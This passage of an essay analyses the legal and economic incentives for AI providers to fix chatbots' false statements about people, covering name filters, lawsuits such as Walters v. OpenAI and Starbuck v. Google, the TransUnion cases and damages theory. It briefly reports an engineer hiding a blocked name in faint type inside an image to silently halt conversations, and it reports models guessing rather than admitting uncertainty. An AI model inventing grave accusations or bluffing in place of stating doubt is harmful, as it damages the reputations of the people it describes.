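"David Mayer" was also on the list, and many people have that name. As Ars Technica pointed out, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. One engineer showed that putting the name in faint type inside a picture of an equation would stop a conversation without the user knowing why. OpenAI lifted the block and said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. It would not say whether the block was connected to the professor's troubles.

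The provider pays for a block once per case, and adding an entry to a list costs it almost nothing. Most of the cost falls on other people, so the fix creates a new externality. If a thousand people share a name and each would pay $10 to use the chatbot normally, blocking that name costs them $10,000 in total, none of which appears in the firm's accounts.

### Suppressing an answer or editing a fact

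A narrower filter blocks one false claim, or one answer to one query, without blocking the person's name. Google can remove an AI overview and still show the links below it. In its public statement, Google did not say whether staff had removed the false text about MacIsaac or the software had written a new summary.

Suppressing a false statement has few side effects but prevents little, because a language model generates new text each time. Among the 12 best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, most question families with any failure had exactly one variant that failed. A wrong answer to one wording therefore poorly predicts the answers to others, and a filter built around that wording may miss the rest. Each new version of a false statement can mean another case for the provider, and some claimants allege that false statements returned after a legal warning.

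A credit bureau can correct a date of birth by changing it in a file, but a language model has no such file, because what it has learned about a person is spread across billions of numbers. This difference was central to the first noyb complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong birthday for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected.

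According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could filter certain prompts, such as his name, only by blocking all information about him. If so, in April 2024 the company could only block everything about him or leave the error uncorrected.

No source had ever called Holmen a murderer, so there was no wrong fact to look up. In a complaint filed in Norway in March 2025, he asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune its model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning could affect other answers. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it. The provider would also have to recheck the correction in each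 new model.

Neither complaint is known to have produced a decision. The Austrian regulator tried to broker a settlement, then concluded that it was not solely responsible for the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending late that year. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* confirmed in October 2026 that the Irish commission had also taken over Holmen's complaint. About a month later, noyb still listed that complaint as pending, 20 months after it was filed.

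### Checking grave claims

A provider could instead set a rule for all claims that a named person committed a crime. Before making such a claim, the system would have to find a source for it and evidence that the source is about that person. The first requirement would have stopped the story about Holmen, and the second might have stopped the one about MacIsaac. The system could still repeat a false claim if the source itself was wrong.

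The provider pays once to build such a check and then a little each time the system uses it, whether or not anyone complains. Suppose one in a thousand of the billion answers in the earlier invented example makes a grave claim about a named person. Checking those million answers at one cent each would cost $10,000 a year. The larger drawback is that the check would withhold some true statements because the evidence of identity was weak. If it withheld 5 percent of the million answers, searchers would lose 50,000 answers a year.

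If the check has the same total cost as the fix in the example and prevents the same total harm, its net gain is $11 million before counting the lost answers. The check is then worth having unless those answers are worth more than $220 each on average. Some, such as a true warning about a violent man, would be worth more than that, but most probably would not, because the searcher could still open the links. This calculation assumes that the check works, which a provider would have to test on real pairs of namesakes.

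### Declining to answer, and retraining

Declining to answer when unsure works against every kind of invention, but it costs the provider more, because users notice the gaps. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

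p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A target of 90 percent means a penalty of nine points.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" rejects setting the penalty for a wrong answer by the real harm as impractical, since harm varies with the question and the users. For false accusations, though, the size of the penalty matters most. Suppose that falsely calling someone a murderer does 10,000 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The system should then answer only if it is more than 99.99 percent sure. A firm that bore 3.5 percent of the harm, as in the invented example, but gained the full value of correct answers would require only about 99.7 percent, which allows a chance of error about 28 times as high.

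In late 2026, models still seldom declined to commit to an answer on *Humanity's First Exam*, doing so in only 4 percent of the responses marked wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39 percent of the questions they failed, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. The exam scores a refusal as a failure, which is reasonable for easy questions about a picture, but the same rule would reward bluffing on questions about obscure people.

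Retraining is the most expensive fix, and the provider pays for it once per model. Adding training text helps with facts that the old text lacked, but some people will always appear in it once or never, and in Holmen's case there was no false article to remove. Retraining can also make the model guess less, but it would then score lower than competitors' models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", for as long as those models keep guessing.

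### Cheap fixes or missing ones

Techdirt presents the name blocks as an easy way for OpenAI to get rid of nuisance threats, which would mean that firms correct errors case by case because doing so is cheap. Firms may instead have no reliable way to fix the root cause. The blocks don't show which explanation is right. OpenAI agreed to filter the claims about Hood in April 2023, before its models routinely searched the web, and a firm with no better option might have done the same.

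OpenAI said in 2024 that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research", which supports the rival explanation that no fix exists. So does theoretical work, cited by Kalai and colleagues, showing that for many kinds of language a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. How much usefulness a model loses by withholding some valid statements depends on the subject. A general assistant that did this on every topic would be much less useful, but one that did it only for unsupported claims that a private person committed a crime would lose very little. The rival explanation is therefore strong for false answers in general but weak for an invention like the one about Holmen.

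Confusion between namesakes is harder to correct, because the system must first notice that two people are involved. Entrepreneur reported that after OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer", ChatGPT replied that the name could refer to several people and asked which one the user meant. This modest remedy protects all the namesakes and adds one question to the conversation.

Providers make root-cause changes when their customers benefit. Web search made ChatGPT more useful to everyone, and noyb accepted that it might also have made a repeat of the false story about Holmen less likely. Search was worth adding for that general benefit, regardless of Holmen's reputation. But search can also lead ChatGPT to confuse one person with another, and preventing that mainly benefits the person the answer is about.

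A firm could therefore leave a reliable fix unused. In the invented example, society gains from a $5 million fix that prevents 80 percent of harms once the system harms 32 people a year. The firm saves $7,000 for each harm it prevents, so it would wait until the system harmed about 890 people a year.

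## Why most injured people never sue

In the invented example, the firm's expected liability is small because only one harm in 50 leads to a payment. The rate can be that low even if courts are not hostile to claimants, because most affected people never reach a court.

### From harm to payment

Before the firm pays, an affected person has to discover the error, trace it to the provider, find a lawyer, and win or settle. Suppose that 40 percent of affected people discover the error, 50 percent of those trace it, 20 percent of those find a lawyer, and 50 percent of those win. The chance of payment is then

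q = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02.

Of the 100 people harmed in a year, 40 learn of the error, 20 can name the provider, four sue and two get paid. Each of these figures seems plausible on its own, although people with severe losses probably try harder than average at every step.

MacIsaac got through the first two steps unusually easily, because the chief's letter gave the reason for the cancellation. An employer who reads a false claim about an applicant in a chatbot's answer may simply interview someone else.

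These early steps limit what better access to courts could achieve. If all 20 people who traced the error found lawyers and won, q would rise to 20 percent, still slightly too low for the $5 million fix to pay for itself.

### Good claims that lawyers decline

A negative-value claim costs more to bring than it can be expected to return. If a lawsuit costs $50,000 and has an even chance of success, any claim for less than $100,000 has negative value, because it would return less than $50,000 on average.

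Someone who has just lost a job can seldom risk $50,000 on a lawsuit with an even chance of winning, so American lawyers often charge a contingency fee, which means the lawyer pays for the case and takes a share of any money recovered, commonly a third. A third of $200,000 is about $67,000, and an even chance of getting it is worth about $33,000. A lawyer who has to spend $50,000 on the case will therefore decline it.

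The lawyer would break even if the chance of winning were 75 percent or the damages were $300,000. Contingency fees therefore work best for people who can document a large loss, such as a cancelled contract, and work badly for someone who suspects they lost several job interviews because of a false answer but cannot prove it.

Users face a further obstacle if the provider's terms of service require arbitration, a private hearing before someone other than a judge. These clauses often rule out class actions too, and American courts generally enforce them. Arbitration may help a person with a $200,000 claim, since it can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. It does more damage to small claims, which are often worth bringing only as a group, and it keeps disputes out of public view.

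Arbitration depends on consent, so an arbitration clause should not normally bind someone who never accepted the terms. A rejected tenant usually has no agreement with the maker of the screening software. But someone a chatbot has made a false claim about may well use the same chatbot. The provider could then argue that this person must arbitrate a complaint about what the chatbot told somebody else. The court's decision would depend on the wording of the clause and how closely the dispute was related to the person's own use.

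### Private and social reasons to sue

More lawsuits would not always make society better off. In 1982 Shavell pointed out that victims decide whether to sue by comparing the likely award with their own legal costs, while society should compare the harm that the threat of lawsuits prevents with everyone's legal costs. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, described this gap as two externalities. Claimants ignore the legal costs they impose on others, which can lead to too many suits, and the benefit of deterrence to others, which can lead to too few.

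*Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli, 2005) adapts an example of Shavell's in which there are too many lawsuits. Taking care costs an injurer $20 and lowers the chance of a $100 injury from 75 to 25 percent. A lawsuit costs each side $61. Victims will sue because the $100 they would recover is more than the $61 they would spend, and the threat makes the injurer careful. The total cost to society, including the remaining lawsuits, is then $20 + 0.25 × ($100 + $122), or $75.50. If nobody could sue, the injurer would take no care and the total would be 0.75 × $100, or $75.

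In the example of the AI provider, too few people sue. Suppose a lawsuit costs the claimant $50,000 and the firm $100,000. If the firm expected all 100 affected people to sue, it would make the $5 million fix and prevent $16 million in losses. Lawsuits by the 20 people still harmed each year would cost them and the firm a total of $3 million, leaving society $8 million better off. But if the only available fix cost $30 million, the firm would not make it even then, and the 100 lawsuits would cost $15 million only to transfer money from the firm to the claimants. Encouraging people to sue therefore makes most sense where a reasonably cheap fix exists.

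### Multiplying the damages

One remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q, as in Shavell's theory, so that the few defendants who pay also pay for the harms that nobody sues over. Hylton and Miceli trace the idea back to Jeremy Bentham. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) uses it to argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts look instead at how reprehensible the conduct was, and sometimes at the defendant's wealth. *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo, 2010) supports punitive damages even when the defendant's behaviour was not egregious, provided that the defendant might have escaped liability. Under that approach, a provider could owe punitive damages for an honest mistake of a kind that usually stays hidden.

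A multiple of 50 would be too high because larger awards attract more lawsuits, which changes q, as Hylton and Miceli point out. Each successful claimant in the example would receive $10 million, so lawyers would gladly represent all 20 people who had traced the error. Ten would win, and the firm would expect to pay about $1 million for each $200,000 harm. It would then be willing to spend up to $80 million on a fix worth $16 million, so it would make even the $30 million version, which costs more than the harm it prevents. It might also have its system refuse to answer many harmless questions about people. Once lawyers respond in this way, the right multiple is about ten, since ten winners at $2 million each would receive $20 million, the total harm.

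Hylton and Miceli use RAND Corporation studies of American litigation to estimate that proper deterrence requires multiplying damages by about two for injury cases overall and 1.5 for car accidents. They find no case for multiplying damages in medical malpractice. They call the estimates preliminary, and their model assumes that victims have no difficulty identifying who injured them. That is reasonable for a car crash, but in the example 80 of 100 people drop out because they do not discover the error or cannot trace it.

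Large multiples also encourage weak lawsuits. With $10 million at stake, a lawyer on a one-third fee would break even on a case with a 1.5 percent chance of success, and a provider might pay to settle cases that it would almost certainly win.

Winners would also receive 50 times what they lost, while most affected people would still receive nothing. If the government kept everything above the actual loss, there would be no windfall and no extra lawsuits, so q would stay near 2 percent and a multiple of 50 would be right. But a firm might then face a $10 million judgment of which the claimant would get only $200,000. The firm could offer the claimant $1 million to settle, which would leave both better off and the government with nothing.

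### Statutory damages, fee shifting and class actions

Legislators have more often tried to make small or hard-to-prove claims worth bringing. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires credit bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A bureau that willfully violates the Act owes each affected consumer either actual damages or statutory damages of $100 to $1,000, and may also owe punitive damages and the consumer's legal fees (*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2021).

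Statutory damages are an amount set by law that a claimant can collect without proving a loss. They help people who cannot show which loan or job they lost because of an error. But a payment of at most $1,000 is too small to attract a lawyer to an individual case, so statutory damages work mainly when combined with the other two remedies.

Fee shifting makes one side pay the other's legal costs. *Suit, Settlement, and Trial* (Shavell, 1982) compared four ways of dividing these costs. With the legal costs assumed above, an even chance of winning $200,000 is worth $50,000 to the claimant if each side pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States. It is worth $25,000 under the British rule, which makes the loser pay both sides' costs, and $75,000 under a rule that favours claimants by letting them recover their costs if they win and pay only their own if they lose.

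Fee shifting does not encourage many weak suits, because the claimant's lawyer collects the award only if the claimant wins. If a $10,000 claim costs $50,000 to bring, a lawyer who would receive the costs plus a third of the damages needs about a 94 percent chance of winning to break even. For the same reason, fee shifting does little for people whose claims are sound but hard to prove.

A class action combines many people's claims in one lawsuit and spreads the cost among them. The claims must have enough in common, and the person who leads the case must have a claim typical of the group. Claims over false matches can meet these conditions, since one crude matching rule may treat thousands of people the same way. Claims over a chatbot's false statements are usually poorly suited to a class action, because the chatbot writes something different about each person and different readers act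 on it.

### Cortez, Ramirez and the terrorist list

TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit bureaus, has faced all of these remedies. In 2002 it began selling lenders an alert that a loan applicant might be on the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people it is generally illegal to do business with. According to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), a vendor's software compared only first and last names, and at first it accepted near matches such as "Cortez" and "Cortes". For tax liens and bankruptcies, TransUnion also checked another detail, such as an address or date of birth. It skipped its usual accuracy procedures for the alerts because it had decided that the Fair Credit Reporting Act did not cover data that a vendor stored.

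Sandra Cortez sued in 2005, after a false alert delayed her car purchase for hours and TransUnion repeatedly told her that no alert existed. A jury awarded her $50,000 for her losses and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000, and the Third Circuit upheld the reduced award in *Sandra Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010). The judges thought that TransUnion should at least have compared birth dates, and called its failure to do so "reprehensible". In October 2010, Treasury officials warned the company that a product without basic checks could harm innocent consumers.

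TransUnion then began calling its alerts "potential" matches and requiring identical names, which lowered the false positive rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. But it kept matching by name alone until 2013, according to the Ninth Circuit.

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a California car dealership with his wife to buy a Nissan. The salesman refused to sell to him, saying he was on "a terrorist list". Ramirez's credit report gave his birth year as 1976 and named two supposed matches, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. His wife bought the car in her own name. When Ramirez called TransUnion, its staff repeatedly told him that his report contained no alert. The company then mailed him a copy of the report without the alert and, a day later, a separate letter that called him a potential match but did not explain how to dispute this. He cancelled a family holiday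 in Mexico, consulted a lawyer and wrote to TransUnion, which then removed the alert.

Ramirez sued in 2012 on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people who received such a letter in the first seven months of 2011. In 2017 a jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, or $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit cut the punitive damages to four times the statutory damages, which reduced the total to about $40 million.

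In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that only people who have suffered a concrete harm can seek damages in federal court. During those months, TransUnion had sent other businesses reports containing the alert on 1,853 class members. These members had standing, meaning the right to bring the claim, because their injury resembled defamation. The other 6,332 lacked standing on the accuracy claim because nobody had shown that the false alerts in their files had harmed them. Only Ramirez had standing to sue over the confusing letters.

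The parties settled for $9 million, and a judge gave final approval in December 2022. People outside the group of 1,853 could share in the money if they proved that a third party had received their report. At the Ninth Circuit's rate of $4,921 each, the 1,853 would have received $9.1 million, so the total fell from $40 million almost exactly in proportion to the number of people with a valid claim.

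The law firm Troutman Pepper reported that the class's lawyers received $4.2 million of the settlement and expected individual members to get more than $2,000. The lawyers' fee was two-thirds of the value of their hours at their usual rates, which implies they did about $6.3 million worth of work, far more than anyone would have done for one person's statutory damages.

TransUnion probably spent too little on accuracy. It already used second identifiers for other records, so checking birth dates probably would not have been very expensive. It also could not show that any of its alerts had been correct. The total harm is harder to establish. Judge McKeown, who dissented in part in the Ninth Circuit, objected that the jury had heard only about Ramirez, whose experience may have been much worse than other people's.

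Cortez's case is better evidence about deterrence than Ramirez's class action. After losing $150,000 and receiving a stern opinion from an appeals court, TransUnion still did not compare birth dates. The effect of the class action is unclear. TransUnion improved its matching after Ramirez sued, but it had asked its vendor for better software earlier, and it made the improvement years before it knew what the suit would cost. The National Law Review reported that a lawsuit filed in August 2020 alleged the company was still using only names.

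In Shavell's theory, companies have enough incentive to prevent harm if they pay for every real harm they cause, so the Supreme Court's ruling does not necessarily weaken deterrence. But when many real harms go unpaid, awards to people who were not harmed can make up some of the difference, and the ruling ended those awards in federal court. It also requires every class member to show a concrete harm before collecting damages. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021), written by lawyers who defend companies, predicted that this would make cases much harder for plaintiffs. TransUnion had records of where it sent each report, but a person whom a chatbot has described falsely may have no way to find out who read the answer.

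### Fourfold damages and a fiftyfold gap

The Ninth Circuit held that the US Constitution limited punitive damages in Ramirez's case to four times the statutory damages. The limit varies by case. Courts have accepted higher ratios where outrageous conduct caused a small loss. *A Financial Economic Theory of Punitive Damages* discusses one such case, in which motel guests bitten by bedbugs each received $5,000 for their injuries and $186,000 in punitive damages. Where the loss is substantial, the limit may be lower than four to one.

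Under the fourfold limit, a person who lost $200,000 could receive at most $1 million, counting both kinds of damages. That is a tenth of the $10 million that the simple formula requires.

The shortfall is less serious if larger awards lead more lawyers to take cases. For a $1 million award, lawyers would take the case of everyone who had traced the error, which would raise q to 10 percent. The firm would then make the $5 million fix, because it would save almost $9 million, including legal costs. If punitive damages were capped at the amount of the loss, the fix would save about $4 million, and the firm would not make it.

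This reasoning assumes that every winning plaintiff receives punitive damages, but such awards are rare. According to *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, 3 to 5 percent of civil cases in state courts go to trial, and fewer than 5 percent of those tried end with punitive damages. To receive them under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a claimant must prove that the violation was willful. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that willfulness might have been a difficult question if Ramirez had sued before the decision in Cortez's case, so even TransUnion might have escaped punitive damages if no court had already warned it.

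## What courts and statutes make AI providers pay for

Few people have taken an AI provider to court over a false statement. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six American defamation suits in the two years to November 2025. Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reported at about that time that no American court had awarded damages in such a case. Nobody knows how many people AI answers seriously harmed in those two years, but if there were 1,000, six suits would mean that only about one in 170 sued. So far, court decisions have affected expected liability mainly by showing lawyers what the next case might be worth.

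### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a claimant generally has to prove that the statement was false, that the defendant communicated it to a third person, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm.

In a defamation claim, publication is harder to prove against a chatbot provider than against a newspaper, because a newspaper prints the same sentence for all its readers, while a chatbot may write a sentence for one reader and usually only the provider has a record of it. According to Inforrm, a British media law blog, chatbots can also give different users different answers to similar questions, which makes it hard to establish how many people saw a false claim. English law also requires serious harm to reputation, and a claimant would struggle to prove this if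 the only reader did not believe the answer.

A private claimant usually has to show only negligence, but a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The evidence must be clear and convincing. It must also show that the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication had that state of mind, as Judge Meghan Adams explained in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Failing to run a cheap check is not enough to show actual malice, so a provider faces little risk of liability to public figures until somebody tells it about an error.

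States also differ on what damage a plaintiff must prove. Delaware does not require proof of financial loss for certain serious accusations. Tennessee never presumes damage but accepts emotional distress as evidence of it.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It blocks most American suits against search engines and social media platforms over what other people write. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that it does not protect text that an AI system generates. The usual reason is that the provider's own software composed the text. Section 230 was not among the three reasons Google gave Adams for dismissing Starbuck's case. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes an early ruling in another case, Bouck, which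 does not bind other courts. It let claims proceed on the theory that generative tools can make a platform a "creator" of unlawful content. If courts agree that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated text, Google will be immune for the links below an AI Overview but not for the overview itself, so it will have a reason to show only links when someone searches for a person's crimes.

Providers rely more on disclaimers. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Google told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the accompanying warnings. Disclaimers cost almost nothing. If courts accepted them as a complete defence, providers' expected liability for every false statement would fall to nearly zero, but the people described would be no safer unless readers heeded the warnings.

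### A false answer that fooled nobody

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly answered that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that this was false. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that ChatGPT had warned him it could not open the document, and that he had a copy of the real complaint.

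The court gave three independent reasons for its decision. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had shown neither negligence nor the actual malice he needed to prove as a public figure. He had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

The court's reasoning about negligence matters most for other claimants. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew would sometimes invent facts. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for any mistake, however careful it was. It also noted that Walters had offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. A private person might therefore still win by showing that a provider had omitted a cheap and effective check on grave claims, an argument close to Learned Hand's test.

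Goldman, a law professor, sees a problem with measuring care by industry standards because OpenAI is large enough to set them. If no provider checks grave claims, none of them is careless by that measure. Hand refused to treat custom as decisive in a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked radios, but courts do not always follow him.

OpenAI also had to pay for its defence. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms and suspected that at least two of them charged over $2,000 an hour. OpenAI paid Walters nothing, so in the AI firm's decision rule these fees are part of r, the cost of handling the matter. Legal fees can give a provider a reason to settle even a weak claim.

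### Errors that returned after a warning

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Feiner reports that Meta settled with him that August and took him on as an adviser. Starbuck had already run successful social media campaigns against Walmart and Harley-Davidson, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), so Meta may have feared a campaign as much as a verdict. A private person with the same claim would have had less leverage.

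In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. He alleges he first alerted the company in December 2023, when its Bard chatbot falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but two months later she wrote that she had failed to help him and had resigned. He wrote to Google in July and August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. All 22 statements at issue in the lawsuit came later, between 14 August and 17 October. They included invented rape accusations and an invented guilty plea over a shooting. Google does not contend that any of them were true.

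Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google in July 2026. At this stage, Delaware's rules required her only to ask whether he could possibly win, and some of his allegations survive only because that standard is low. He claims that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 people and that Google deliberately biased its AI against him, but both claims came from the AI itself. Adams would not reject either one before the parties had exchanged evidence. Language models often invent such details, however, so both claims may fail.

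Starbuck's letters are better evidence, because a jury could find actual malice if the responsible people at Google read them, could have stopped the false statements and did nothing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, also argues that continuing after such a warning might be enough, because the relevant knowledge is the company's, not the software's. Adams postponed the question of the disclaimers because she had no evidence of which warnings readers saw. Her ruling does not make Google pay anything, but Google must now hand over evidence or settle, which makes similar claims more valuable.

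James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois also concerns errors that allegedly continued after a warning. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and his story became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence, and later stated that the sentence was for murdering three women. The series is about his attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer, so the software may have mixed up the two men.

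According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that the company privately apologised for an unknown error. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026 but did not rule on the effect of a disclaimer, because the parties disputed whether one had appeared. The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. His amended complaint, filed in October, alleges that in June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an overview again said he had received a life sentence, and that in late September another called him a former drug "kingpin". He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page and apparently $250 million near the end, so his demand is a poor guide to what Google might pay.

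If a provider is liable only for errors that continue after a warning, it has a reason to correct the reported error but little reason to look for others. In the invented example, 20 of the 100 people harmed each year trace the error to the provider. Suppose they all complain, and suppressing each false statement costs $1,000. The provider would spend $20,000 a year and owe nothing as long as the corrections held. If half of them failed and all ten of those people won, at $300,000 a case, the provider would lose another $3 million, which is still less than the $5 million cost of the root-cause fix. But repeated failures would encourage it to build filters that catch a false claim however the model words it.

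### A company with cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has the evidence of damage that Walters lacked. In the complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), the company alleges that its employees discovered in September 2024 that Google was telling searchers Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River over deceptive sales practices. Google's answer cited four web pages. By the company's account, none of them supported the claim, and two were about a lawsuit against other solar businesses and did not mention Wolf River. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. The false statement was still online when the company sued in March 2025, six months after employees found it.

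One Wolf River customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google had published, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Claimants have an incentive to choose high figures. But Wolf River appears not to be a public figure, so it probably needs to prove only negligence, and it can name contracts it lost.

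In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. Many lawyers think large companies prefer federal courts, partly because federal judges dismiss more cases, so the ruling may have improved Wolf River's chances a little. No verdict is publicly known. An award of $24.7 million would pay for the $5 million fix in the invented example for almost five years, but few individuals could prove a comparable loss.

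### Two German rulings

A regional court in Munich issued a preliminary injunction against Google on 28 May 2026. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* describes how AI Overviews had confused two local publishers with other companies and accused them of fraud and of trapping customers in subscriptions. According to PPC Land, the publishers' lawyers emailed Google a formal warning on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

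Google argued that it had only gathered other people's information and deserved the legal protection of a hosting service or a search engine. The judges disagreed because the software had composed a new text, including claims found in none of the cited pages, and Google alone controlled the software. German courts have treated search engines leniently because people need them to navigate the internet, but the judges thought people could manage without AI Overviews.

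The judges also noted that nobody might be responsible if Google were not, because the publishers could not sue the cited websites over claims those websites had never made. Labeling the text as AI-generated did not help Google, because casual readers have no reason to check a confidently worded answer against its sources.

Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order, which gives it a strong incentive not to repeat these particular claims. The order protects only the two publishers, awards them no damages, and can be appealed. The finding that Google is directly responsible for its overviews could matter more, since it would also help people who had not warned the company first. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court had accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but it refused plastic surgeons an injunction over an overview about medical procedures because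 it found that the text was not false when read in full.

### When a user dies

Families of users who died have brought another kind of claim, arguing that the chatbot is a defective product. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of a suit over a teenager's suicide proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The defendants were Google and Character Technologies, which ran the companion chatbot service Character.AI. In January 2026 they agreed to settle this suit and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025.

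OpenAI and Character.AI both changed their products before any jury had decided a case. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Two months later, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. That ban was a crude fix, but it addressed the root cause because it applied to every young user the company could identify, even though the company lost part of its audience.

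These changes suggest that a provider will sometimes act on a rare harm when someone dies. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed, because newspapers, senators and the Federal Trade Commission were pressing the companies during the same months. The families also had advantages that most people harmed by false statements lack. They found the conversations on their children's devices, so they knew which product was involved.

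Although the deaths were rare, many users have conversations like the ones that preceded them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A firm can find such conversations and test whether a change to the model improves its replies. But when ChatGPT falsely wrote that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had killed two of his sons, nothing in the conversation showed the error. The product changes are therefore weak evidence that providers will fix errors that ruin a stranger's reputation.

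### How jurors divide the blame

OpenAI denied causing Adam Raine's death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. Jurors in such a case may have to divide the fault between the provider and the people involved. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how people do this by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

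Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the firm that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again.

In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI system, at least part of the system's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user once the system was no longer a party. If the deploying firm answered for its system as an employer answers for an employee, the firm would take over that whole share. Some of this shift is arithmetic, because the remaining parties' percentages must still add up to 100. But in 26 of the 95 responses where the researchers could account for this, the victim or the user still received more than a proportional share.

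One participant initially assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 percent to the deploying firm, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI system. When the system was excluded from the allocation, the victim's share rose to 25 percent and the user's to 45 percent, while the firm's fell to 30 percent. If the victim had lost $200,000 and each defendant paid only for its own fault, the firm would owe $60,000, compared with $110,000 if it had absorbed the system's share. The victim would bear $50,000.

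Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for firms and users who are careless with generative AI. Under this rule, the victim could collect the remaining $150,000 from the firm if the user had no money. The victim would still lose the $50,000 that reflects their own share of the fault.

When a small change in fault can greatly change the payment, jurors might be tempted to invent some fault for a rich firm so that the victim gets paid. Study participants showed little sign of this. After learning about such a rule, they moved their assessment of fault across its threshold in only 10 of 258 responses, while the comparison group did so in 3 of 131.

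None of the hypothetical cases involved defamation, and the participants decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. A disclaimer can still shift blame in a similar way. In Walters's case, the court relied partly on the warnings and on Riehl's ability to check the answer, which left it to the reader to catch the error.

### What the statutes cover

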